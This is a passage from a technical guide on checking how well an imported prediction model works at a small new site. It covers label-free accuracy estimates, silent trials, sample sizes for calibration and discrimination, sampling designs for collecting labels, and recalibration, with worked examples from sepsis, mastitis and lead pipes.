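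More elaborate corrections than temperature scaling also fell short on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on four classification datasets, adding simulated cloud at five levels of severity. They fitted each temperature on 400 clear images. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

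These figures imply that the cloud lowered the model's confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so average confidence must have fallen from at least 80% to about 70% or less. But accuracy fell by 50 points, so an operator watching confidence would have noticed a change but badly underestimated the loss of accuracy.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of five separately trained classifiers. It required five times as much training and reduced calibration error somewhat under moderate cloud, but for one version of Prithvi it increased the error under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian process classifier, which represents uncertainty about the model itself, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. They used artificial cloud and did not retrain the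 encoders, so the results might differ in a real cloudy region or with a fully retrained model.

### Three ways to estimate accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. The simplest is to average the scores. If the average is 90% on 1,000 local cases, the method estimates that 900 of the predictions are right. This works only if the model is calibrated on the local cases, and the operator doesn't yet know whether it is.

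Garg and colleagues proposed a less direct method, average thresholded confidence. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on labelled source cases that it was not trained on, and measure its accuracy. Suppose it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 900 of those cases exceed. Suppose it is 62%.
3. Run the model on unlabelled target cases and count how many exceed the same threshold. Suppose 760 of 1,000 do.
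4. Report 76% as the estimated accuracy.

The number of cases above the threshold has to match the number of correct predictions, but the cases themselves need not be the correct ones. The method can therefore tolerate an overconfident model. It still assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness carries over to the new site well enough for the two numbers to keep matching.

The third method is importance weighting. El-Hay and Yanover applied it to summary statistics, but an analyst can also calculate the weights from unlabelled local records. The estimate is correct if the model does as well for each kind of patient locally as at the source, because the weights correct only the mix of patients.

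The labelled source cases can themselves be a poor sample. *Beyond the Training Distribution* uses intensive care outcomes such as a raised troponin level, a sign of heart damage. The records contain this outcome only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test within 24 hours. In simulations with both a different mix of patients and selective testing, correcting for only one of them could misstate a model's performance.

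Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets after temperature scaling at the source. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and real accuracy in some of their tests. They derived the importance weights from the model's confidence and applied the threshold to a score based on all the class probabilities.

| Test images | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Threshold |
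|---|---|---|---|
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, subtypes absent from training | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |

The threshold method was the most accurate in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the test contained unfamiliar subtypes. This last row represents a hospital with a kind of patient absent from the source's data. The researchers also proved that the method works in a simple artificial setting where only the strength of a misleading clue changes, but it overestimates accuracy there if the range of the genuine clue narrows.

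### MOVAL and rare classes

Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare outcome. At the 20-bed hospital, a program that predicted "no sepsis" for every patient would be 95% accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore built MOVAL (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026), a free tool that also estimates sensitivity (the share of real cases the model finds), precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and AUROC.

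MOVAL calibrates each class separately because a single temperature can make average confidence match overall accuracy while leaving the model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It adjusts confidence among the cases assigned to each class until it matches the model's accuracy for that class on labelled source data, then combines several such estimates. The adjusted probabilities can be used to estimate sensitivity. If the flagged patients' risks add up to 12 and all patients' risks add up to 20, the model would be estimated to have found 12 of 20 cases, a sensitivity of 60%.

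In the most relevant test, the researchers trained a classifier on one collection of skin lesion photographs and applied it to seven others from different institutions. The accuracy estimated from average confidence differed from the classifier's real accuracy by 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the threshold method and 3.9 for MOVAL.

Across three classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, but 8.1 for AUROC, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. A hospital's model with an estimated sensitivity of 70% could easily have a true sensitivity of 54%. Of the 197 shifts covered by these averages, 190 were artificial distortions of small everyday photographs and only seven were real moves between institutions. The researchers also chose different combinations of estimates for different tasks and measures, and a site without labels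 could not check its own choice.

Li and colleagues say that MOVAL works best when both sites define the outcome in the same way and have similar patients and outcome rates. It is meant for changes of scanner or imaging protocol. An organisation importing a model from a much larger one can rarely count on all three conditions, and it can't confirm from inputs alone that the outcome definitions match or that the outcome rates are similar.

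### When missing data look like a different population

Importance weighting can go wrong even when only the software that prepares the data has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one test, the new data contained more customers who seldom listened. In another, the customers were the same, but a fault replaced the listening records of half of them with zeros. A third test combined the two changes. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

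| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records replaced with zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats customers with zeros as truly inactive, so it gives more weight to old customers who had stopped listening. Those old customers were likely to cancel, but new customers who are active and wrongly recorded as zeros are not. Optimal transport matches each new case with a similar old one and uses that case's outcome. It assumes that only the recording has changed, so it fails when the customers have changed but the recording has not. When both had changed, each method did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same.

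The clinic that recorded untested D-dimers as normal has the same problem. Importance weighting would count its patients as people with normal results, among whom clots are uncommon, and would estimate the model's performance for a healthier group than the clinic's actual patients.

Leest and colleagues propose taking a known fault and reproducing it in older, labelled data. An analyst blanks or alters the same fields in the old records, weights the old cases using only fields that the fault didn't affect, and measures the model's performance again. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing fields, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for ordinary importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. A small clinic could ask the source operator to run a simple version of this test by setting every D-dimer value in the operator's labelled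 records to normal and reporting the new AUROC and calibration.

This covers only faults that somebody has identified. In a twelve-week demonstration with the subscription model, where outcomes took 37 days to arrive, the estimates missed a sharp deterioration in the eighth week that none of the simulated faults had caused. The cancellation rate had almost doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

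### Two farms with identical data

Better calibration or weighting can't remove the underlying problem. Suppose two farms, each with 1,000 cows, import the same mastitis model. The cows' ages, milk yields and conductivity readings are the same on both farms and match those at the source. The model gives 100 cows on each farm a risk of 80% and the other 900 a risk of 5%. On Farm A, infection affects milk as it did at the source. On Farm B, the most common bacterium seldom raises conductivity, and most high readings have another cause.

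| | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected cows among the 100 with a risk of 80% | 80 | 30 |
| Infected cows among the 900 with a risk of 5% | 45 | 150 |
| Average confidence | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Real accuracy | 93.5% | 78% |
| Share of infected cows the model finds | 64% | 17% |

Average confidence gives an estimate of 93.5% on both farms. Importance weighting gives the same estimate, because the farms' inputs match the source and so every weight is 1. Any method that uses only the source records, the model and the farm's inputs must give both farms the same estimate, so it must be wrong on at least one. Testing the milk of 20 cows from the high-risk group would probably distinguish the farms, since about 16 would be infected on Farm A and about 6 on Farm B.

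The two farms illustrate why, as Garg and colleagues proved, estimating accuracy requires an assumption about the shift. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. In the blood-cell study, for example, a correction that assumes pure label shift lowered F1 in all 18 combinations of image collection and cell mix because the images had also changed.

Later theoretical work has looked for weaker assumptions but still needs one. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses an assumption that lets the inputs and the outcome rate change together in a restricted way. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related impossibility result for sets of possible outcomes that are meant to hold for every class.

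Another response is to compare the model with one trained on broader data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a model's own outputs are a poor reference after a shift, because its confidence may no longer match its accuracy and similar models can agree on the same wrong answer. Their method, FRAP, also runs a general image model such as CLIP, which was trained on varied images and captions. It adjusts the general model's temperature to make the two models' probabilities comparable, averages them with more weight on the more confident model, and measures how well the original model agrees with the average.

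FRAP's average error was 6.5 percentage points with CLIP and 7.3 with a different general model, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. The gain with CLIP is small, and it depends on the outside model being right where the imported one is wrong. CLIP may recognize a dog in an unusual drawing, but a small utility has no equally broad model of leaking pipes. An outside model also would not settle the case of the two farms, because it would receive the same readings from both.

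### Using the estimates as an alarm

If average confidence or estimated accuracy drops well below the source figure, the cases or the way the site records them has probably changed, which is a reason to stop and check the model. If the estimate stays high, the model could still be failing, as at Farm B, so a label-free estimate is never a reason to approve a model.

An alarm of this kind takes little effort to run and works early. If confidence has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between patients, the average over 100 patients has a standard error of 1.5 points. The 20-bed hospital would have 100 admissions in about three months, and might see five cases of sepsis among them. It could detect a 10-point fall in confidence long before it could detect a similar fall in sensitivity. The hospital needs the source operator's average confidence for comparison and should decide in advance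 how large a drop requires action.

Li and colleagues, who built MOVAL, suggest three triggers for a manual review: an estimate below the site's minimum standard, large disagreement between confidence scores, and a predicted mix of outcomes far from the source's. The review starts with the data, because a wrong unit or an empty field can cause all three and is usually quick to correct. If the data are correct, the site needs some real outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting a change in the outcome rate takes fewer outcomes than detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. On the two farms, however, 12.5% and 18% of the cows are infected, and that difference alone would not show that the model finds only one in six infected cows on Farm B.

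## Measuring performance locally with few recorded outcomes

Once the 20-bed hospital starts recording outcomes, it will see about 20 cases of sepsis a year. That is enough to expose a large error in its model, but not to show that the model is accurate.

The earlier model came from a site where 20% of patients had the outcome and was moved to a hospital where 5% do. Over the first three months or so, the hospital admits 100 patients. The model predicts 20 cases among them and about five occur, a gap that chance would almost never produce. If the model instead predicted 25 cases a year and 20 occurred, the hospital would need more than seven years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

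### What to decide before the trial

A local validation has six steps, and the first three come before anyone looks at results.

1. Define the outcome, the period in which it counts and who decides whether a case has it.
2. Choose the predicted risk at which staff would act, and the current practice that the model has to beat.
3. Set the pass mark, and decide what to do if the result is unclear.
4. Run the model silently on live data and store every prediction with its time and inputs.
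5. Collect outcomes for every case or for a random sample, using people who can't see the predictions.
6. Report discrimination, calibration and decision benefit, each with a 95% interval.

The first step deserves the most care because the Epic results changed so much with the definition of sepsis. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) graded how rigorously studies had established their outcomes. The top grade went to methods such as clinical review, imaging and explicit clinical criteria, and the bottom grade to unchecked billing codes, patients' own reports and vague definitions. Of 63 analyses, 39 earned the top grade. A small hospital may start with only billing codes, but with 20 cases a year a doctor can read the charts.

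When an outcome takes too long to observe, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with it. For example, a hospital could count transfers to intensive care within two days while it waits for data on deaths within 30 days. This works only if the two outcomes are closely related at that hospital.

Decision benefit is the least familiar of the measures in step 6. The usual version is net benefit, which weighs the cases a model finds against its false alarms:

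net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × z/(1 − z)

N is the number of patients, z is the risk at which staff act, TP is the number of patients above z who have the outcome, and FP is the number above z who don't. If staff act at a risk of 10%, z/(1 − z) is one-ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one case found. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom become septic.

| Policy | Patients flagged | Septic patients among them | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
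|---|---|---|---|
| Imported model | 150 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Existing paper score | 100 | 27 | 18.9 |
| Act on everyone | 1,000 | 50 | −55.6 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model has a net benefit of 16.7, which makes it as useful as a test that finds 16.7 septic patients with no false alarms. It finds more septic patients than the paper score, but its extra false alarms outweigh that gain. The difference in net benefit could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the model alone runs from about 6 to 28. The hospital would have good evidence that the model is better than nothing, but none that it should replace the paper score.

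### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model runs on live local data, but the people who make decisions don't see its output. This protects patients from a bad model and keeps its predictions from affecting the outcomes used to test it. If nurses saw a high score and gave antibiotics early, some patients would never become septic, and the model's correct warnings would look like false alarms.

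In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their own model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data, but 0.50 on the 523 kidney scans in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

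The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. Comparing only the patients would have revealed real differences but missed the cause of the failure.

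Correcting the file format restored the model's ability to rank obstructed kidneys above healthy ones, but its cut-off still didn't perform as it had in testing. The team had chosen the cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. On the original test images, it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 31% of healthy kidneys. In the silent trial, with the format corrected, it caught 98% or more but wrongly flagged about 70% of healthy kidneys. The team retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where the AUROC was about 0.91 and the model wrongly flagged just under half of healthy kidneys.

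The 523 scans came from 150 infants, 45 of whom had an obstruction. Scans of the same child resemble each other, so a calculation that treats them as 523 separate cases gives an interval that is too narrow. A farm that records each cow twice a day has the same problem, and can avoid it by treating each cow as one case or using a method that allows for repeated measurements.

The length of a silent trial depends mainly on the outcome being predicted. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of silent running at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with 1,052 admissions. The model predicted length of stay, so every discharge supplied an outcome. The 20-bed hospital would need more than two and a half years to reach as many admissions, and would by then have had about 53 cases of sepsis.

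An evaluation that hides the model's output may be easier to get approved than a trial that affects care. In an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, local governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation because the output was hidden, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

Hospitals have little agreed guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a worldwide review of these trials, which found huge variation in methods and measures. Some trials reported only measures of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The reviewers belong to Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026)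 looked more broadly for evidence on clinical AI after development and found 18 studies. Few of these followed models in live use, and those that did came mostly from high-income settings and leaned towards radiology, so a small rural hospital has few examples to copy.

### Observed and expected events

The simplest check of calibration is to divide the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks. This is the observed/expected ratio, or O/E, and it should be 1. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, set out how many patients a validation needs for this ratio and other measures. Their calculation for O/E rests on its standard error on the logarithmic scale:

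SE(ln(O/E)) = √((1 − φ)/(N × φ))

Here φ is the outcome rate, so N × φ is the number of events. With 1,000 patients and a 5% rate there are 50 events, and the standard error is √(0.95/50), or 0.138. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from e^−0.27 to e^0.27 times the estimated ratio, or 0.76 to 1.31 times. When the outcome is rare, the interval's width depends almost entirely on the number of events, and halving it takes about four times as many events.

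Whether that interval is too wide depends on the decision. If the model's average predicted risk is 5% and 50 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome, the true average risk is probably between 3.8% and 6.6%. A ward that acts when predicted risk reaches 10% might accept that uncertainty, although the ratio doesn't measure errors at particular levels of risk.

To pass, the whole interval should fall within the range the hospital accepts. Suppose that range is 0.67 to 1.5. After one year, with 20 cases, the interval around a perfect ratio of 1 is 0.65 to 1.53, so even a perfect result would narrowly miss. With 50 cases, a ratio of 1 would pass, but a ratio of 1.2 would have an interval of 0.92 to 1.57 and be inconclusive. The hospital should decide beforehand whether an inconclusive result means a longer silent trial or no model.

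### Why the calibration slope needs more cases

The calibration slope is harder to estimate because it depends on differences in predicted risk between patients. If every patient had a predicted risk of 5%, the hospital could check whether 5% was right on average, but not whether higher predictions go with proportionately higher risks.

The formula for the slope's standard error simplifies to

SE(β) = 1/√(N × A × V)

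where A is the average of p(1 − p), p is a patient's actual risk, and V is the variance of the predictions on the log-odds scale, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). If the spread of the predictions halves, V falls to a quarter, and the validation needs about four times as many patients. A small hospital that transfers its sickest patients before they appear in its outcome data may have exactly this problem.

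The table shows the formulas' results for the hospital if the model is well calibrated and 5% of patients become septic. The predicted risk for 95% of patients is between 0.5% and 20% when predictions are widely spread, and between 1.7% and 11% when they are bunched. The last column uses the interval widths that Riley and colleagues chose in their example: 0.22 for O/E, 0.1 for the AUROC and 0.3 for the slope.

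| Measure, with its assumed true value | 400 patients, 20 septic | 1,000 patients, 50 septic | Patients needed for the chosen width |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E of 1 | 0.65 to 1.53 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 6,100 |
| AUROC of 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 1,900 |
| Slope of 1, predictions widely spread | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.68 to 1.32 | 4,400 |
| Slope of 1, predictions bunched | 0.08 to 1.92 | 0.42 to 1.58 | 15,000 |

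The formulas are only approximate with 20 events, but the conclusion is clear enough. At 400 admissions a year, the hospital would need 37 years to reach the last figure. The O/E target is stricter than this hospital needs, because Riley and colleagues chose it for an outcome that 43% of patients had. When an outcome is that common, the same relative error means a much larger absolute error.

Their example was ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts whether patients hospitalised with COVID-19 will deteriorate. A new validation needed 347 patients to estimate the AUROC, 423 for O/E and 949 for the slope, so they recommended at least 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Narrowing the slope's interval from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would have raised the minimum to 2,137.

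An older rule of thumb is to use a sample with 100 events and 100 non-events. In simulations of the COVID-19 model with about 100 events, the observed risk for patients with the same prediction varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from one sample to the next, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. With 949 patients, it varied by 5 to 15 points. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, concluded from a wider set of simulations that assessing calibration often requires more than 200 events. The spread of the predictions affected the precision of the AUROC much less than the precision of the calibration estimates.

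The sample size calculation can mislead if its inputs are wrong. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which concerns coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, used Riley and colleagues' software to calculate a minimum of 330 patients with 33 events. The validation exceeded this, with 443 patients and 43 events, but its AUROC of 0.69 had an interval from 0.61 to 0.77, so the model could be poor or fairly good. The calculation had also assumed predictions centred on a risk of about 46%, when only 9.7% of the children had the outcome. Riley and colleagues say that the assumed predictions must match the outcome rate. Risks near 50% carry more information about the slope than risks near 10%, so the mismatch made the slope look easier to estimate than it was.

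A hospital with 20 or 50 cases should therefore report the slope with its interval but not base its decision on the slope. The AUROC, O/E and net benefit are more informative at this size. *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) also recommends an interval no wider than 0.1 for the AUROC. Its free web tool calculates how many patients a hospital needs to compare a new model with an existing score on the same people.

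### Planning for uncertainty about the model

Awkwardly, Riley and colleagues' method requires the user to enter guesses about the model's performance before measuring it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace each fixed guess with a range of plausible values. Their software draws a set of values from those ranges, simulates a validation with them, records the width of each interval and repeats this thousands of times.

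They tried it on ISARIC 4C, pretending that the model had not yet been tested in London and using results from eight other British regions to set the ranges. The standard method called for 1,056 patients, more than the earlier 949 because the inputs were slightly different. The Bayesian method called for 1,064 to get the desired interval width on average, which leaves a large chance that the actual interval will be wider. The number rose to 1,181 for 90% assurance, meaning a 90% probability that the interval is no wider than planned.

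That is a modest increase, partly because the eight regions had tens of thousands of patients and their slopes were close. A rural hospital with results from one distant source would have to enter much wider ranges and use more judgement to choose them.

The same paper also covers value of information, which is how much better the decision would be after the study. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that a model would bring a net benefit of 4 per 1,000 patients and a 30% chance that it would do a net harm of 6. Adopting it now has an expected benefit of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. If the hospital could find out first which was true, it would adopt the model only if it was beneficial, for an expected benefit of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8 per 1,000 patients.

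A real trial is less reliable. If it reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 6 = 1.88, so the trial is worth 0.88 per 1,000 patients, about half as much as perfect information. At 400 admissions a year, that equals one extra septic patient found every three years or so. A group of hospitals with 100,000 admissions a year would find 88 extra septic patients a year from the same trial. Small operators therefore have a good reason to share a trial, provided that they also look at each site's results.

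In the COVID-19 example, 306 patients were enough for a 90% chance of correctly identifying the best policy at a threshold of 20%. A sample of 522 was enough for every criterion except the slope. Increasing it to 1,181 added only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommended 522. An operator that cares mainly about one decision can often manage with fewer cases than one that wants accurate probabilities for every patient, but it needs more if it also wants to recalibrate the model.

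All these intervals reflect the limited number of local cases and treat the model as fixed. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) adds the uncertainty that comes from the model's limited training data. In its case study, that uncertainty made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score and 78% for the calibration slope. An operator deciding whether to use a finished model can rely on the ordinary interval. The wider interval helps in deciding whether to spend money on more validation cases or on a model fitted to more data.

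### When a check finds no errors

A model with an error rate of several percent can get a few dozen predictions right in a row, and small operators often conclude from such a check that the model works. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is 4.9% for 60 cases. This rate is approximately 3/n.

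| Random cases checked, none wrong | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

One error among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. An operator that keeps checking until it gets a clean run of 60 has proved much less than the table suggests, because it has ignored the earlier errors. Repeated checks after launch need their own limits for the same reason.

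When an outcome is rare, finding no cases in a small sample can be very weak evidence that a model works. Suppose the hospital reviews 60 patients whom the model called low-risk and finds no sepsis. The sepsis rate in this group could still be 4.9%, practically the same as the 5% among all patients, so the review hardly shows that the model can distinguish low-risk patients from the rest. Checking patients who had sepsis is more useful. If the model flagged all 20 of last year's cases in time, its sensitivity is probably at least 86%.

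### Digging to check predicted pipe material

Some outcomes already exist but are expensive to observe. Many water utilities don't know which of their service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the main, are made of lead. A model can predict the material from the age of the house, its location and old records, but somebody has to dig to check the prediction.

Suppose a small utility has 1,000 service lines and can afford 100 digs. An imported model flags 200 lines as lead. Unknown to the utility, 160 of those are lead, and so are 40 of the 800 unflagged lines.

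If the utility digs only at flagged addresses, it will find lead about 80% of the time and the model may look accurate, but the utility will learn nothing about the 40 households whose lead pipes the model missed. Digging wherever the road is already open can also mislead, because those streets may differ from the rest. The utility needs to dig at randomly chosen addresses in both the flagged and unflagged groups.

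Choosing a set number from each group is called stratified sampling, and the results need to be weighted by group size. If the utility digs at 50 of the 200 flagged addresses and 50 of the 800 unflagged ones, and finds lead pipes at 40 and 2 of them respectively, 42% of the sampled addresses have lead. The estimate for the whole network is 200 × 40/50 + 800 × 2/50 = 192 lead lines, or 19%.

With prediction-powered inference, the utility starts with the model's count for the whole network and corrects it using a random sample of true labels. Suppose 100 random digs reveal five lines that the model wrongly flagged as lead and three lead lines that it missed. The model overcounted by two in the sample, which scales to 20 in the whole network, so the corrected estimate is 200 − 20 = 180. The correction removes the model's bias on average, even if the model is poor, because the sampled lines are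 chosen at random.

The table compares the methods for this utility. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated number of lead lines. It leaves out a small reduction that applies because the network is finite.

| Use of 100 digs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random digs, without using the model | 40 lines |
| Random digs, correcting the model's count | 28 lines |
| 20 random flagged lines and 80 random unflagged lines | 26 lines |

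Without the model, the utility would need about 230 digs to match the stratified result. The saving depends on the model's accuracy, and in this example it mislabels about 8% of lines. If it mislabeled about 25%, correcting its count would give a larger error than ignoring the model. Refined versions of the method avoid this by giving poor labels less weight.

How best to divide the digs also depends on the purpose. A utility that wants to avoid digging up good copper should check more flagged lines. One that worries about missing lead pipes that families drink from should check more unflagged lines, because any missed pipes are there, even though each dig seldom finds one. If 60 random digs among the 800 unflagged lines found no lead, roughly 5% of the 800, or nearly 40 homes, could still have lead pipes.

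Digging a single hole can also produce the wrong label. A line may be copper near the main and lead near the house because the utility replaced only its own part. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, as issued in October 2024, address both problems by requiring water systems to inspect a random sample of the lines they list as non-lead, except those with stronger evidence, and to check each sampled line in at least two places. A utility should check for later amendments before planning its digging.

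### Saving labels in a hospital

The same designs work for chart reviews, but they save less reviewing when the outcome is rare. The model in the earlier example flagged 150 of 1,000 patients, including 30 of the 50 with sepsis. If the hospital reviews all 150 but has time for only 140 of the other 850, it might find three septic patients among those 140. That suggests 18 missed cases in total and a sensitivity of 62%. But three out of 140 is compatible with about 4 to 52 missed cases, and so with a sensitivity between 37% and 89%.

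The hospital can do better by dividing the unflagged patients further. Those who later received antibiotics or moved to intensive care are more likely to have been septic, so it could review all of those patients and a random sample of the rest. It still has to review some patients who seemed perfectly well, because skipping them would assume that the model and the staff never miss the same case.

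Prediction-powered inference based on the sepsis model would help the hospital only slightly. A well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.75 leaves most of the uncertainty about individual patients, so using its predicted risks to estimate the sepsis rate would reduce the estimate's variance by only about 6%. A second source of labels would help more, such as software that reads discharge notes and agrees with a doctor in nearly every case. The doctor could review a random sample, and the hospital could use the software's labels for everyone else, using the sample to correct for the software's mistakes. These labels must not come from the sepsis model, because comparing its predictions with its own labels would reveal none of its errors.

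## Recalibrating the model on a small local sample

A site can use the outcomes it collects during a silent trial to correct the model as well as to measure its performance. An analyst can do most of this recalibration in a spreadsheet. But every correction is estimated from a few local outcomes, so it can add more error than it removes.

Recalibration also doesn't remove the need to find out why the predictions are wrong. The clinic that recorded untested D-dimers as normal could raise all its predicted risks until they matched its clot rate on average. The model would still give two otherwise similar patients the same risk, even if only one of them would have had an abnormal test. *Against reflexive recalibration* adds that nobody has agreed on what counts as local, and that patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris.

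### Five corrections

The table lists the corrections in order of how much local data they need, from least to most. "Old" is the imported model's predicted risk, and "new" is the corrected risk.

| Correction | Formula | What the site needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for the outcome rate | logit(new) = logit(old) + logit(local rate) − logit(source rate) | The two outcome rates |
| Refit the intercept | logit(new) = a + logit(old) | Predictions and outcomes for the same cases, to estimate one number |
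| Refit the intercept and slope | logit(new) = a + b × logit(old) | The same, to estimate two numbers |
| Isotonic regression | Any curve that never falls as the old risk rises | Many outcomes at every level of risk |
| Refit the whole model | New weights for all inputs | Nearly as many outcomes as a new model |

The first two corrections keep patients in the same order, and so does the third if b is positive. Isotonic regression creates ties. Only refitting the whole model can improve the ranking, but refitting can also worsen it. The third correction is often called Platt scaling or logistic recalibration, and temperature scaling for a two-class model is its special case where a is 0.

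### Adjusting for the outcome rate

In the earlier example, the outcome rate was 20% at the source and 5% at the target, so the adjustment lowers every prediction by 1.56 on the logit scale. A hospital can make this adjustment with only a count of its cases, without linking them to individual predictions.

The adjustment assumes label shift, and it can count the same difference twice. Suppose the local rate is lower because the patients are younger, and age is one of the model's inputs. The average prediction may then already be 5%, and the adjustment would cut it to about 1%. A site should check its average prediction before it changes anything.

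The source rate in the formula must also be the rate built into the model's output, which may differ from the rate among the source's patients. EchoNext-Mini, a public neural network, uses electrocardiograms to estimate the probability of eleven heart conditions and of having at least one of them. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, applied it to 45,878 patients at a hospital that had not supplied its training data. The average predicted probability of having at least one condition was 44%, close to the actual rate of 47%. For the individual conditions, however, the average predicted probabilities ranged from 28% to 42%, while the actual rates ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%.

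The model made the same error on test data from its own source hospital, so moving it had not caused the error. Its outputs looked as if each condition affected about half of all patients. The researchers therefore added the logit of each condition's rate in the published training data to the logit of the model's output, which required no local outcomes. If that rate is 5%, a raw output of 50% becomes 5%, and one of 80% becomes 17%.

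| Condition | Patients who had it | Average prediction as released | Average prediction after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened wall of the left ventricle | 22.4% | 41.9% | 21.1% |
| Weak pumping by the left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% |
| Poor function of the right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% |

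The correction removed most of the error, but predictions for the right ventricle were still almost twice as high as they should have been. For fluid around the heart, the corrected predictions were less accurate than predicting the local rate for every patient. Recalibration with local outcomes fixed both problems. The adjustment also left the calibration slopes almost unchanged, including one of 0.56 for a leaking pulmonary valve.

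Recalibration corrected an error that came with the model, which is little evidence that it would correct one caused by different patients or practices. To check for an inherited error of this kind, a small operator can ask the source operator whether the developers gave rare outcomes extra weight, as Laven did with breaking pipes, and whether they corrected the probabilities afterwards.

### Refitting the intercept

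Suppose a hospital has 500 cases with an average predicted risk of 12%, and 30 of them, or 6%, have the outcome. The shift is approximately

a = logit(0.06) − logit(0.12) = −2.75 + 1.99 = −0.76

This would be exact if all the predictions were the same. When they vary, software finds the value of a that makes the new predictions add up to 30, which is somewhat further from zero. The standard error is approximately

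SE(a) = 1/√(N × φ × (1 − φ)) = 1/√(500 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 0.19

where N is the number of cases and φ is the local outcome rate. With 100 cases and six events, it would be 0.42. The table shows the consequences for a patient whose old predicted risk was 30%.

| Local sample | Shift, with 95% interval | New predicted risk, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, 30 events | −0.76 (−1.13 to −0.39) | 17% (12% to 22%) |
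| 100 cases, 6 events | −0.76 (−1.58 to 0.07) | 17% (8% to 31%) |

With 100 cases, the hospital can't rule out that the original 30% was right.
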